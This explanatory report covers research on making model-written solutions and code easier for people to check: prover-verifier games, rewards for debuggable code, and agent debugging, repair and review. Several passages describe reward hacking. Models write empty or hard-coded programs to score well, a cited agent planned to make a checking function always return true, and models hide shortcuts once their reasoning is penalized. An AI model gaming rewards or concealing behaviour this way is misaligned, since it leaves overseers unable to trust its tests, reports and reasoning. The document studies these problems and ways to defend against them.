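Ideally, the helpful prover is always right and the verifier always accepts its solutions (*completeness*), while no sneaky prover of the same kind can get a wrong solution accepted (*soundness*). Kirchner and colleagues proved that an idealised version of the game reaches equilibrium exactly when both conditions hold. Real models only come close, so the researchers trained them in rounds:

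1. The verifier sees correct and wrong solutions to the same problem and learns to score the correct ones higher. If V is its score, training increases the value of log σ(V(correct) − V(wrong)), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^−d).
2. The prover practises both roles by reinforcement learning, while the verifier stays fixed.
3. The prover's new solutions, including the sneaky ones, join the verifier's training data. Both models then start again from their original state.

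The prover's reward depends on V′, which is the solution's score minus the average score of the other attempts in its batch and itself:

Reward = c × h × V′ if V′ is above 0, and −1 otherwise

Here c is +1 for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong one, and h is +1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky role. Suppose a batch contains four solutions:

| Solution | V′ | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
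|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Wrong | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Correct | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover receives a penalty for a correct solution if the verifier rates it as unconvincing. The researchers also tried a reward that put correctness first and gave the prover the verifier's score only when the solution suited the prover's role. This worked less well. They suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart by style without learning to spot mistakes.

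### What the game did for human checkers

The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler over the rounds. An early solution added 45 and 90 to get 110, then subtracted 110 from 150 to get 33. A later one calculated how many gallons of paint two flatmates needed to cover 1,150 square feet if each gallon covers 400. Every step looked sensible, but it gave 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so its answer was four gallons instead of three. The verifier also improved, and the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool it.

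The results depended on the verifier's size relative to the prover's. Training went similarly when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When it had a ten-thousandth, the prover wrote repetitive nonsense. When the two were the same size, the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to follow, and the verifier didn't get harder to fool. The researchers can't rule out that better training settings would have fixed either problem.

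In the main human test, 75 people made 15,983 judgements, again with 45 seconds for each. They judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately from one round to the next. By the end, the helpful prover solved many more problems than the original model, and its solutions were as easy to judge. The evidence that people found the sneaky solutions harder to judge is weaker because it comes from a pilot with ten people, who saw the rounds in order over a month and may have learned or tired during that time.

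Training for legibility lowered accuracy, an effect Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. The helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, while the model trained only for correct answers solved about 80%. The researchers point out that this gap may overstate the loss, because the prover had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text. A model that could do its rough work elsewhere might lose less accuracy.

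Using the game for code would be harder. A grader can look up the one right answer to a word problem, but tests check a program on only some inputs, so a deliberately faulty program could pass them. People in the experiment only had to say whether a solution was right, whereas someone debugging has to find the faulty line. They could also read a whole solution in under a minute, while a failure in a program may start in one file and show up in another. Kirchner and colleagues illustrated the legibility problem with a terse sorting program but left training on code to future work.

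### Letting one model solve and another explain

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid the tax by splitting the prover's job between two models. They first trained a *solver* only to get the right answer and then left it unchanged. They trained a second model, the *translator*, to rewrite the solver's solution in a form a small verifier could check, while keeping the same answer.

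The translator also has a sneaky role, in which it argues for a wrong answer. Kim and Lee gave it the right answer in this role, so that it could avoid that answer without having to solve the problem. In its honest role, the translator earns a positive reward only if the solver was right, the translator kept the solver's answer, and the verifier rated the translator's version as more convincing than average. The translator therefore can't earn a positive reward by making the solver's mistake look good.

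| Model | Correct answers on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. The gap between the solver and the ordinary game is much larger than in the OpenAI experiment, perhaps because Kim and Lee used small, older models. They also mention that their ordinary prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of the gap.

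Kim and Lee report that the translations became shorter and more structured, and that the sneaky translator took longer to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. These are hopeful signs, and the experiment shows that the method avoids the loss in accuracy. But it doesn't show that people benefit, because Kim and Lee didn't test the translations on them.

For code, a translator would rewrite a working but tangled program as a clearer one. It would have to preserve everything the program does, and checking that is much harder than checking a single number. If the company ran the clear version, any translation error would introduce a new fault. If it ran the original and gave people the clear version to read, they might search it for a fault that exists only in the original. A translator with information about what the code is meant to do could correct a mistake without reporting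 it, removing the line that a person needs to find.

### Rewards for readable code

Research on code has used simpler methods than these games. Developers can ask a model for clean code, show it the warnings from an *analyzer* (a program that checks code for likely problems without running it), or use those warnings as part of a reward. Kadam reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve model-written code and retested some of the methods.

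Asking for good code did little to improve it in these re-tests. When four models had one attempt at each task, their code had 4 to 7 more maintainability warnings per thousand lines if the prompt included an instruction to write good code. The task descriptions already specified the desired quality, so the instruction added less. Orlanski and colleagues had more success with GPT-5.5, perhaps because their instructions specifically targeted bloat and the agent was extending a larger program.

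Feeding the warnings back to the model removed 61% to 64% of them. But for all four models, another model used as a judge rated the revised code lower than code picked as the best of several samples, and human raters saw no clear difference between the two. The method revises finished code and doesn't train the models, but it shows that the number of warnings can fall this much without a benefit that people notice.

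Kadam also trained two models by reinforcement learning with a reward that combined tests and analyzer warnings. Training cut warnings per thousand lines by about half compared with a single attempt from the untrained models. Kadam and a colleague rated the code without knowing which method had produced each program. They scored the trained models' code only 0.07 points higher on a five-point scale than the best of four samples from the untrained models, well within the margin of error of 0.26.

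Rewarding quality alone works much worse. Kadam describes REAL, a method that trains models to write secure and maintainable code. Its developers found that a model rewarded only for quality wrote programs that were empty or contained only comments. An empty program has no complicated functions, unused variables or security holes, so it can get a high score. In another study that Kadam cites, nearly empty output scored 100% on a standard maintainability index.

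The usual remedy is to reward quality only when the code works. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, recommends this approach. One of its examples is Posterior-GRPO, which rewards good reasoning only after the program has passed its tests. This rule stops a model from earning points with an empty file, but not with a program that hard-codes the expected answers, because that program passes the tests.

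Many published gains also look smaller when compared with a simple alternative. Kadam compared 66 techniques on one mid-sized model, Gemma 4 31B, with a method called *best-of-n*, in which the model writes several programs and the method keeps the one ranked highest using analyzers. Most techniques did better than a single attempt. Only one beat best-of-n by more than the margin of error on the quality it was meant to improve, while 22 did worse. With 66 comparisons, chance alone would produce about two such wins. Only 15 of the techniques aimed at readability or maintainability, and Kadam scored those with an analyzer, so the comparison can't show whether any of them helps people find faults.

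A reward could instead come from a model trained to predict how readable people find a program. Kadam found no well-documented study that used such a model for reinforcement learning and then measured the result independently, and none seems to have appeared since. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) compares rewards for format, syntax, analyzer checks, similarity to a known solution and passing tests, but its benchmarks measure only whether the programs are correct.

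One obstacle is that readability is hard to predict. In a study that Kadam cites, readability scores from language models correlated with people's ratings at 0.25 for Java code and 0.02 for Python. Other research found that models' verdicts on code changed when someone renamed variables or added comments. A model trained on such a score could learn to add comments whether or not they helped readers.

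*Back to the Future* (2026) sets out a better way to test a readability score before using it. It compares the score with human ratings of 1,100 pieces of code and checks whether the score drops when someone deliberately makes the code harder to read. A score that fails the second check would be useless as a reward, because a model could write less readable code without lowering its reward. But even a score that passes both checks predicts people's impressions of code, which can differ from how well they find faults in it.

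### A reward for faults that a debugger can find

A more direct approach would be to reward the model when a debugger can find faults in its code. Rewards for fault localization already exist, but those in Masud and colleagues' survey train the model that searches for the fault. Similar rewards could train the model that writes the code. The design below is an illustration with invented numbers.

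The coding model writes a program, and a thorough set of hidden tests checks it. If the program passes, the training software makes ten copies and puts one small fault in each. It keeps only faults that make a test fail. A *proxy debugger*, a model that stands in for a human one, receives each copy with its failing test and has to name the faulty line. The coding model then earns:

Reward = g × (1 + 0.5 × share of faults found)

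Here g is 1 if the program is correct and 0 if it isn't.

| Program | Faults found | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and easy to debug | 8 of 10 | 1 × (1 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 1.4 |
| Correct and harder to debug | 5 of 10 | 1 × (1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 1.25 |
| Wrong | not tested | 0 |

A correct program always receives a reward of at least 1, however hard it is to debug, so the model gains nothing by submitting an empty file. The extra term also lets the model keep learning from tasks it has already mastered, which a pass-or-fail reward doesn't.

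This reward could still lead to a legibility tax. Suppose the model can write in a compact style that is correct 80% of the time, where half the seeded faults are found, or in a plainer style that is correct 75% of the time, where 80% are found. The compact style earns 0.80 × 1.25 = 1.00 on average and the plainer one 0.75 × 1.4 = 1.05, so training would favour the style that is wrong more often. It would do so as long as the plainer style's accuracy stayed above about 71%, or about 78% if the weight were 0.1 instead of 0.5. Whoever sets the weight therefore decides how much accuracy to give up for code that is easier to debug.

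A measure based on ten faults is also noisy. If a debugger finds 65% of faults on average in each of two programs, the numbers it finds when given ten faults in each would still differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. Training averages over many programs, so some noise is tolerable, but reliably showing that one program is easier to debug than another would take more than ten faults.

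The choice of proxy matters at least as much. The best models now locate faults so reliably that, if used as the proxy, they would find nearly all ten in almost any program, and every correct program would earn about 1.5. A very weak proxy would find almost none. The OpenAI researchers had a similar problem with verifiers that were too small or too large. A useful proxy would struggle with the same programs as people do, and developers would have to check this by giving both the same faults to find.

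### How a model could game the reward

The reward would be easy to game if the proxy debugger could read the comments. A model could write a comment such as "subtract the discount here" next to every subtraction, and if the training software then changed a minus to a plus, the comment would reveal the bug. Such comments would help much less with the model's own mistakes, because a model that wrongly believes it should add the discount would write a comment that matches the faulty line.

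Removing comments before the proxy sees the code stops them from giving away answers, but it also removes the incentive to write useful ones. That loss may be small, because the students in the zic-zac-zoe experiment understood their agent's code better when comments made up a smaller share of it. Names such as `price_minus_discount` can also give away answers, but removing names would be a mistake because descriptive ones help people find faults.

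A model could also fill its programs with needless checks. If a program checks the result of every line, any seeded fault stops it at that line, and the proxy finds the fault at once. A few such checks are good practice, but hundreds would lengthen the program and bury its logic, much as the mathematics model padded its solutions by solving each problem several times. The extra length would hinder a person reading the program but not the proxy. Developers could limit length, or penalize each line beyond the length of the shortest correct program in the batch. That penalty would need to be small, because the shortest program isn't always the clearest.

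The model might also adapt to the kinds of faults used in training. If the inserted faults are only swapped arithmetic signs and numbers shifted by one, the model could put every sign and number on its own labelled line, or add simple calculations in which such faults are easy to spot. Its score would rise even if people still struggled to find a missing case or a value that went wrong three functions earlier. Developers can guard against this by keeping some types of fault out of training and using them only for evaluation. If the proxy gets better at finding the training types but not the held-out ones, the model has learned to make only the training types easier to find. Sneaky provers could supply some of the held-out faults, since they learn to make mistakes that are hard to see.

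The reward could also favour programs that memorise the tests. In a program that lists the expected answers, a seeded fault changes one entry, and the failing test shows which one. The proxy would find all ten faults, and the program would earn the maximum of 1.5. The formula is safe only if g reliably indicates that the program is correct. This is a serious weakness, because Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that about a quarter of the patches that passed SWE-Gym's hidden tests were wrong. Tests on inputs the model never sees would catch most memorised answers.

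None of these defences can rule out tricks that nobody has thought of. The model may learn to write code whose faults are easy for the proxy to find but not for people. Using several different proxies would make this harder, but the direct check is to have people look for faults in programs that were not used in training.

### What human trials would cost

A suitable trial would compare two copies of a model, one trained with the extra term and one without. Developers would look for one fault in each program without knowing which copy wrote it, and no developer would see two solutions to the same task.

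Suppose people find 65% of the faults in the ordinary model's programs, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 75%. They would need about 325 attempts per model to meet the usual standard of an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Attempts by the same person or on the same task tend to resemble each other, so 1,000 attempts in total would be safer.

| Type of trial | Assumed time per attempt | Total time | Pay at $100 an hour |
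|---|---|---|---|
| Short programs with seeded faults | 5 minutes | 83 hours | about $8,300 |
| Large programs with realistic faults | 30 minutes | 500 hours | $50,000 |

The hourly rate is an assumption, halfway between the $50 and $150 that METR paid developers. The totals leave out the cost of preparing the faults and checking the answers. For comparison, the main human test in the mathematics experiment took at most 200 hours of judging.

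Using people to calculate the reward would cost far more. A single pass over 1,000 training tasks, with eight programs per task and ten faults per program, would need 80,000 searches. At five minutes each, the searches would take about 6,700 hours and cost $670,000, and training usually needs many passes. A proxy is therefore hard to avoid during training. People could still check the result at the beginning, partway through and at the end for about $25,000 if the programs were short.

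A company that trains large models could easily afford that sum. Recruiting participants may be harder, since Böhme and colleagues needed two years to find twelve. Repeat participants would also get used to the model's style, so each trial would need some new people.

### When training changes only what a model reveals

A model might respond to a penalty by hiding a behaviour instead of giving it up. Kirchner and colleagues warn that this could happen if developers train a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. Suppose a model lost points whenever its reasoning mentioned a shortcut. It could stop taking shortcuts, or it could keep taking them without mentioning them, and anyone who read only the reasoning couldn't tell which had happened.

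The same could happen with a reward for code that looks easy to debug. The proxy covers only the program and the seeded faults, so a model could tidy those parts and keep its shortcuts elsewhere, such as in a settings file or in the tests it writes for itself. The comparison isn't exact, because a model can change its reasoning without affecting its answer, but the program is itself the output, and changing it to make faults easier to find can be a real improvement. The danger is greatest for features that can change without affecting how the program runs, such as comments and names.

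A model's reasoning is also one of the few places where developers might catch it gaming its reward. Kadam cites a training run in which an agent planned to pass its tests by making a checking function always return "true". A developer who penalized such plans might stop seeing the plans without stopping the behaviour. Kirchner and colleagues suggest leaving the reasoning alone and training a separate model to turn it into a readable solution. For code, this would mean applying the localization reward only to the finished program and using hidden tests to catch shortcuts.

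## Whether machine debuggers, rollback or proofs can replace human debugging

Making code easier for people to debug is pointless if they no longer need to debug it. Some people argue that they don't, and compare coding agents to compilers, which translate programs into machine code. Programmers rarely read machine code because compilers are reliable. Agents can already find faults in short programs faster than people can, for less than a cent each. If an agent fails, people can undo its change or have the code rewritten, and they can ask for a mathematical proof of the most important parts. People would decide what they want and judge whether they got it, without tracing faults through the code.

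### How well agents find faults in short programs

Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this view in *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* They put 610 faults into 144 Python solutions to problems from LeetCode, a site for practising programming. Each faulty program had one changed line, with an error such as a wrong variable or a number off by one. Three agents received the problem description and the code, and had to name the faulty line. They had no tests and, in the basic condition, couldn't run the program.

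The researchers also rewrote every program in five ways that left its behaviour unchanged. They shortened variable names to single letters, split up expressions, restructured loops and conditions, added code that does nothing, or combined all of these.

| Agent's model | Original programs | Rewritten programs | Rewritten programs, with tools to run them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol 6.1 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
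| Qwen 3.8 | 98.8% | 97.9% | 99.2% |
| Luna 6 | 98.2% | 96.7% | 98.8% |

Sol 6.1 took about five seconds and cost about a third of a cent per original program. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, people found 67% of the seeded faults in unseen programs and spent about four minutes on each program. The comparison is loose, because those people didn't know how many faults to look for, whereas the agents knew there was exactly one. The agents could also explain what they had found. Daxerer and colleagues checked 60 answers that named the exact line, and the explanation identified the fault in 59 of them.

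The task was close to ideal for a machine. The original solutions had a median length of 8 lines for easy problems and 19 for hard ones, and the descriptions specified exactly what each program should do. The problems are also public, so they may have been in the models' training data, and the models may have compared the code with a memorized solution. Daxerer and colleagues warn that the result doesn't carry over directly to large projects, vague specifications or faults that involve several statements. A typical real bug in Böhme and colleagues' 2017 experiment involved ten statements.

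Earlier models were much more fragile. *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability* (Haroon, Khan and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of them on Java and Python programs averaging 250 lines. Whenever a model located a fault, the researchers made harmless changes to the program, such as adding misleading comments or code that never runs, and asked again. In 78% of cases, the model missed the fault it had just found. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found a loop that stopped one row early in a program for a chess puzzle, but picked a different line after the researchers changed two names and added a misleading comment. The models also did much better near the top of a program. Of the faults they located, 56% were in the first quarter of the lines and 6% were in the last.

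The rewriting probably didn't cause all of that 78%. Haroon and colleagues retested only faults that a model had already found, and a model that found a fault by luck could miss it on the retest even if the program hadn't changed. The programs in their study were also more than ten times as long as those in the later experiment, so we can't tell from the two studies how much of the improvement comes from better models and how much from shorter programs.

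### Code that agents can debug and people can't

Shortening names to single letters made no clear difference to any of the three agents in the 2026 experiment, but people find faults faster when names are whole words. Adding useless code that made the programs about five times as long hardly affected the agents either, although a person would have had far more lines to search.

The agents struggled more with restructured loops and with conditions wrapped in double negatives ("if it is not the case that x is not positive"). These changes lowered Luna 6's score by up to 3.8 percentage points. In about 70% of their new errors, Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8 blamed a doubly negated condition that was correct. People may well struggle with such conditions too, but the experiment didn't include any.

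An agent's success at debugging a program is poor evidence that a person could debug it. If a company relied on its agents to find faults, names in the code could become meaningless and useless code could pile up without affecting the agents' results. The company might discover the problem only when an agent failed and a developer had to take over.

### Finding bugs in large projects

Agents do far worse when they have to find the bugs in a large program themselves. Lieret, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-sweep*, collected 4,068 real bugs from 100 open-source projects, including the numerical library NumPy. They gave agents an old version of each project, told them only to find and fix all the bugs, and checked the results with hidden tests. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed 4.7% of the bugs. It fixed 13.4% in projects with fewer than 100,000 lines of code and 1.2% in those with more than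 500,000.

On 20 of the projects, with 684 bugs in total, the researchers varied what they told the agent.

| What the agent received besides the code | Bugs fixed by GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.8% |
| Names of the files to change | 11.0% |
| The lines to change | 19.2% |
| The original bug reports | 75.3% |
| The bug reports and the lines, with a separate run for each bug | 87.3% |

Bug reports describing what was wrong helped the agent far more than being shown where the faults were. When it was shown the faulty lines, the agent fixed only a fifth of the bugs. This share rose to 39.2% when each bug had its own run, so part of the difficulty was handling many bugs at once. But an agent may also have no reason to change a line without a description of what the line is supposed to do, which the bug reports provided.

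The 4.7% understates what agents can do. Agents earned credit only for bugs that the projects' developers later fixed, so repairing a real but unreported bug earned no credit. The tested models are also no longer the newest. Still, the gap between 4.8% and 75.3% on the same projects is too large for the scoring to explain.

This result partly supports the case against human debugging, because a user can report a failure without reading any code, and the agent can then locate and repair the fault. But a quarter of the reported bugs in this test remained, and someone would have to fix those in a program that the team may no longer know. The tool in *SHERLOC* (2026) ranks the right file first for 84% of the bugs in one standard collection, but the paper notes that locating faults well doesn't automatically lead to more resolved issues.

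### Whether models repair code or rewrite it

Someone who checks an agent's fix has to read what the agent changed. If the agent writes a forty-line patch for a one-line bug, the person has to check all forty lines, any of which may contain a new fault.

The *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) measures how much models change when they fix bugs. It puts one or more bugs into a working program and calculates two numbers:

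Precision = necessary line changes in the bugs that the model fixed / all line changes

Recall = bugs fixed / bugs in the program

Suppose a program has two one-line bugs, and a model fixes both but changes eight lines. Its recall is 2/2, or 100%, and its precision is 2/8, or 25%. The actual scoring is slightly more lenient, because it allows a few extra lines if the fix needs them.

In the main set of 5,751 programs, GPT-5.1-Codex passed all the tests for 76%, but its edits had a precision of only 40%, despite instructions to change as little as possible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed about as often, with a precision of 72%. When the prompt didn't ask for small edits, precision fell sharply for every model tested, and GPT-5.1-Codex dropped below 20%. Letting models run tests and try again helped them pass more often but didn't make their edits more precise.

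The next table gives results for a harder set of 484 programs. Some are files from real projects, and the bugs can span several lines.

| Model | Programs that passed all tests | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 68.6% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.3% | 60.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.8% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.1% | 77.8% |

Newer models are more precise, though about two fifths of GPT-5.5's changes were still unnecessary. The main set probably makes models look worse than they are, because the researchers removed 1,838 programs that most models had repaired perfectly. In a sample of patches that passed the tests but changed too much, two thirds of the unnecessary edits altered code that was already correct, and only about 8% came from rewriting the whole solution. In another sample, of failed patches that contained some correct edits, 39% had fixed every original bug but introduced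 a new one.

Stoica, Rebedea and Mihaescu (2026), in *Large Language Models for Programming*, compared models' repairs with people's. They collected failed programs from seven users of the contest site Codeforces, and the same users' corrected versions. When the user's fix left at least 90% of the program unchanged, GPT-5.1's fix was only about 83% as similar to the original as the user's was. When the user's fix was larger, GPT-5.1 preserved about as much of the program as the user did.

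The models often did better when they wrote a new program instead of patching the faulty one. Where users had kept 80% to 90% of their code, GPT-5.1 solved 98% of the problems from scratch and 86% by patching. The advantage of starting again disappeared for the smallest fixes, where GPT-5.1 solved 93% from scratch and 95% by patching. Contest problems favour starting again, because each has a complete description and the models may have seen solutions in training. A prompt designed to limit changes made GPT-5.1's patches for the smallest fixes closer to the original code, but lowered its success rate from 95% to 90%. A team that insists on small, easily checked patches may therefore get more incorrect ones.

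### What suggested fixes do to human debugging

Several experiments have tested whether a machine's suggestions help people debug. Tao, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids*, asked 95 people, including 28 software engineers, to fix up to five real Java bugs. For each bug, participants saw either the name of the faulty method or a patch from a repair tool of the time. All the patches passed the tests, but other developers and students had rated some as much more acceptable than others.

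| Help that participants received | Correct fixes | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the faulty method | 48% (52 of 109) | 17.3 minutes |
| Higher-rated patch | 71% (82 of 116) | 14.7 minutes |
| Lower-rated patch | 33% (37 of 112) | 16.3 minutes |

*Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?* (Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun, 2024) also found that a bad patch was worse than no patch. It tested 40 developers, with a median of six years' experience, on nine real bugs. Some of the machine-written patches they were shown were correct, and others were "deceptive", meaning that they passed every available test but were wrong. Compared with having only the tests, a correct patch raised the odds of success by 14,000%, and a deceptive one lowered them by 65%. A developer with an otherwise even chance of success would therefore have a chance of more than 99% with a correct patch and about 26%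 with a deceptive one. The patches' effects did not differ significantly between novices and experienced developers, so experience may offer little protection against deceptive patches.

Both experiments used repair tools much weaker than current agents. Better agents make fewer wrong suggestions, so their help is more valuable on average. But the harm from each wrong suggestion could stay the same or grow, since people who rarely see a bad patch have less reason to look for one.

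People also judge patches by more than whether they work. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) showed 125 people, mostly master's students, two fixes for each of four real security flaws. Participants valued correctness, but also preferred fixes that made clear how they solved the problem, kept the program's existing behaviour and looked easy to install. The researchers then falsely told them that a person had written one of the two fixes. Most ignored this, but some switched to the supposedly human patch. A patch can be easy to follow and still be wrong, and because the experiment measured preferences, it can't show whether participants recognized a wrong fix.

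Checking suggestions also takes time. In a randomized trial at Meta, an AI system wrote patches in response to reviewers' comments. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports that reviews took longer when reviewers could see these patches, because they felt responsible for checking them in addition to the author's code. Meta then collapsed the patches so that reviewers saw them only if they chose to.

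### Whether one model can vouch for another

If people are easily misled by a plausible patch, a second model could check it for them. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested this with 90 patches that agents had written for Django, a system for building websites. All the patches passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong by stricter standards. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every patch at three effort settings. They could read the project's code and run their own tests.

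Every model accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches at every setting, and the worst accepted 78%. The models also rejected between 6% and 20% of the correct patches. Their reviews are still useful. If one in six incoming patches is wrong, 83% are correct before review, while 91% of those that Opus 5.5 accepts at medium effort are correct. A review at that setting cost about nine cents. The students in Wen and colleagues' experiment also approved between 30% and 48% of wrong programs, though on a different task.

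The main objection to relying on a second model is that it may miss the same faults as the first. Opus at medium effort accepted 26 of the 55 wrong patches, and the smaller Haiku at high effort accepted 28. If their mistakes were independent, they would have accepted about 13 of the same patches (55 × 26/55 × 28/55), but they accepted 21 of the same ones. Adding Haiku to Opus would have stopped only five more wrong patches.

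All three reviewers belong to one model family, and the mistakes of a reviewer from another company might be more independent. But in Chuyifei Zhang's study, two different large models had about equal difficulty recognizing wrong programs that one of them had written. Some mistakes may be hard for any current model to detect.

Training on the same public code could also cause shared blind spots. In the many reviews where Opus seemed to have memorized the official fix, it accepted 71% of the wrong patches, compared with 46% in its other reviews. It may have checked whether a patch resembled that fix instead of whether it worked. But patches for well-known bugs may also have been harder to judge.

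The reviewers probably did better than these numbers suggest. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the bug report may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the model had described the defect. Shen and colleagues suggest that it may have treated the defect as outside the request. (Two of the three work at Trust My Bot, whose software uses model reviewers.) A second model can't settle a disagreement like this by reading the code more carefully, because someone has to decide what the program should do.

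A model reviewer also protects less well against code that a person or model has made harmful on purpose. Shen and colleagues cite an experiment by Trad and colleagues in which a model judge detected deliberately bad security patches with an average accuracy of only 55.4%. A second model's approval is useful evidence about ordinary mistakes, but a test that the first model had no access to, or a person who knows what the users need, will often add more than another review by a similar model.

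### Undoing a change

Rollback, or undoing a change, needs no diagnosis. It works best when someone notices the failure quickly, because other changes soon come to depend on the faulty one. In SWE-sweep's projects, the lines that developers repaired had already gone unchanged for a median of 481 days, and the fix came a median of 293 days later. A team that returned to the last version without the fault would lose more than a year of other work. The typical bug is probably younger than this, because SWE-sweep uses versions in which many known bugs existed at once, and long-lived bugs are more likely than short-lived ones to be present in any such version.

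A team can try to undo only the faulty change and keep everything after it. Suppose an agent changes how an online shop rounds its prices in March, another agent builds a tax report on the new rounding in June, and a customer notices the error in November. Undoing the March change corrects new orders, but it leaves eight months of invoices wrong and may break the tax report.

To clean up after a fault, someone has to know which records it affected and which later features rely on the changed code. They need to understand how the parts of the system fit together, even if they don't know which line was wrong. Teams lose this kind of understanding as cognitive debt builds up. Undoing a change also can't recover data that an attacker has already copied. And if an agent wrote the whole program in one go, fault included, there is no fault-free version to restore.

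### Generating the code again

Starting over avoids the search for a fault and doesn't require an earlier version. The Codeforces results show that it can work very well for small, fully described problems. A team could go further and maintain only the description and the tests, generating a new program whenever the old one fails.

The check that a new program has to pass limits how reliable the program can be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of an agent's attempts are correct and the tests catch 70% of the wrong ones. The team keeps generating until a program passes. Of every 100 attempts, 80 correct programs and 6 wrong ones would pass, so about 7% of accepted programs are wrong (6/86). More attempts won't lower this figure, because the team stops at the first program that passes. A better test would lower it, but writing one often requires someone to work out why the last program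 failed.

If a request is ambiguous, each new program a model writes from it may repeat the same misunderstanding. For example, "orders from the last month" could mean the past 30 days or the previous calendar month, and the model may use the same reading every time.

Large programs pose a further problem because nobody has written down everything their users rely on. A payroll system may have a special rule for one group of employees that appears only in the code. If an agent regenerates the program from its description, that rule disappears. Whoever approves the replacement has to know which old behaviour was intended and which was a fault, and make sure the new program can read the old one's data. What people had learned about the old code also no longer applies, so they have to debug the next failure in a program that is new to everyone.

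### Proving that the code is correct

A machine-checked proof can show that a program meets its *specification*, a precise statement of what it should do, for every possible input, whereas a passing test covers only one. A separate program checks each step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote the code or the proof. This largely answers the worry about shared blind spots. If agents wrote the proofs as well as the code, the work of writing them might no longer be an obstacle.

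A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, which may itself be incomplete. Suppose the specification for a discount requires only that the final price never be below zero or above the original price. A program that sets every price to zero meets both conditions, and a proof of this would be valid. Someone has to notice that the specification should also state how much each coupon takes off, and then decide what happens when a customer uses two.

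Real projects often leave such questions open. When Lieret and colleagues built SWE-sweep, they kept a bug only if three models agreed, in repeated checks, that the project's own code and documents showed the behaviour to be wrong. This rule excluded 40% of the candidates. Some of those may have been clear to a person, but a large share of real bugs seems impossible to recognize without knowledge from outside the project. An agent could write a specification for such a project, but it would have to guess at the missing parts, and a proof would show only that the code matches those guesses.

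Proofs also rest on assumptions about everything outside the program, such as the libraries it calls and the data it receives. If another system starts sending prices in cents instead of euros, a program that has been proven correct will calculate the wrong totals without violating its specification.

Programmers still have to debug when they work with proofs. In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (Huang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2025), programmers fixed bugs with or without the help of language models, and proof software checked whether their fixes met the specification. A person or a model still had to find each fault and propose a fix. The sample was too small to settle how much models help.

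The comparison with compilers also fails here. A programming language has exact rules that determine whether a compiler's output is a faithful translation, but a request in everyday English doesn't. A formal specification restores exact rules, but it can contain mistakes, and for a large system it can be long. If a proven program does something its users didn't want, a person has to trace the failure to the clause of the specification that allowed it, change that clause, and check that the new version doesn't rule out anything the users need.
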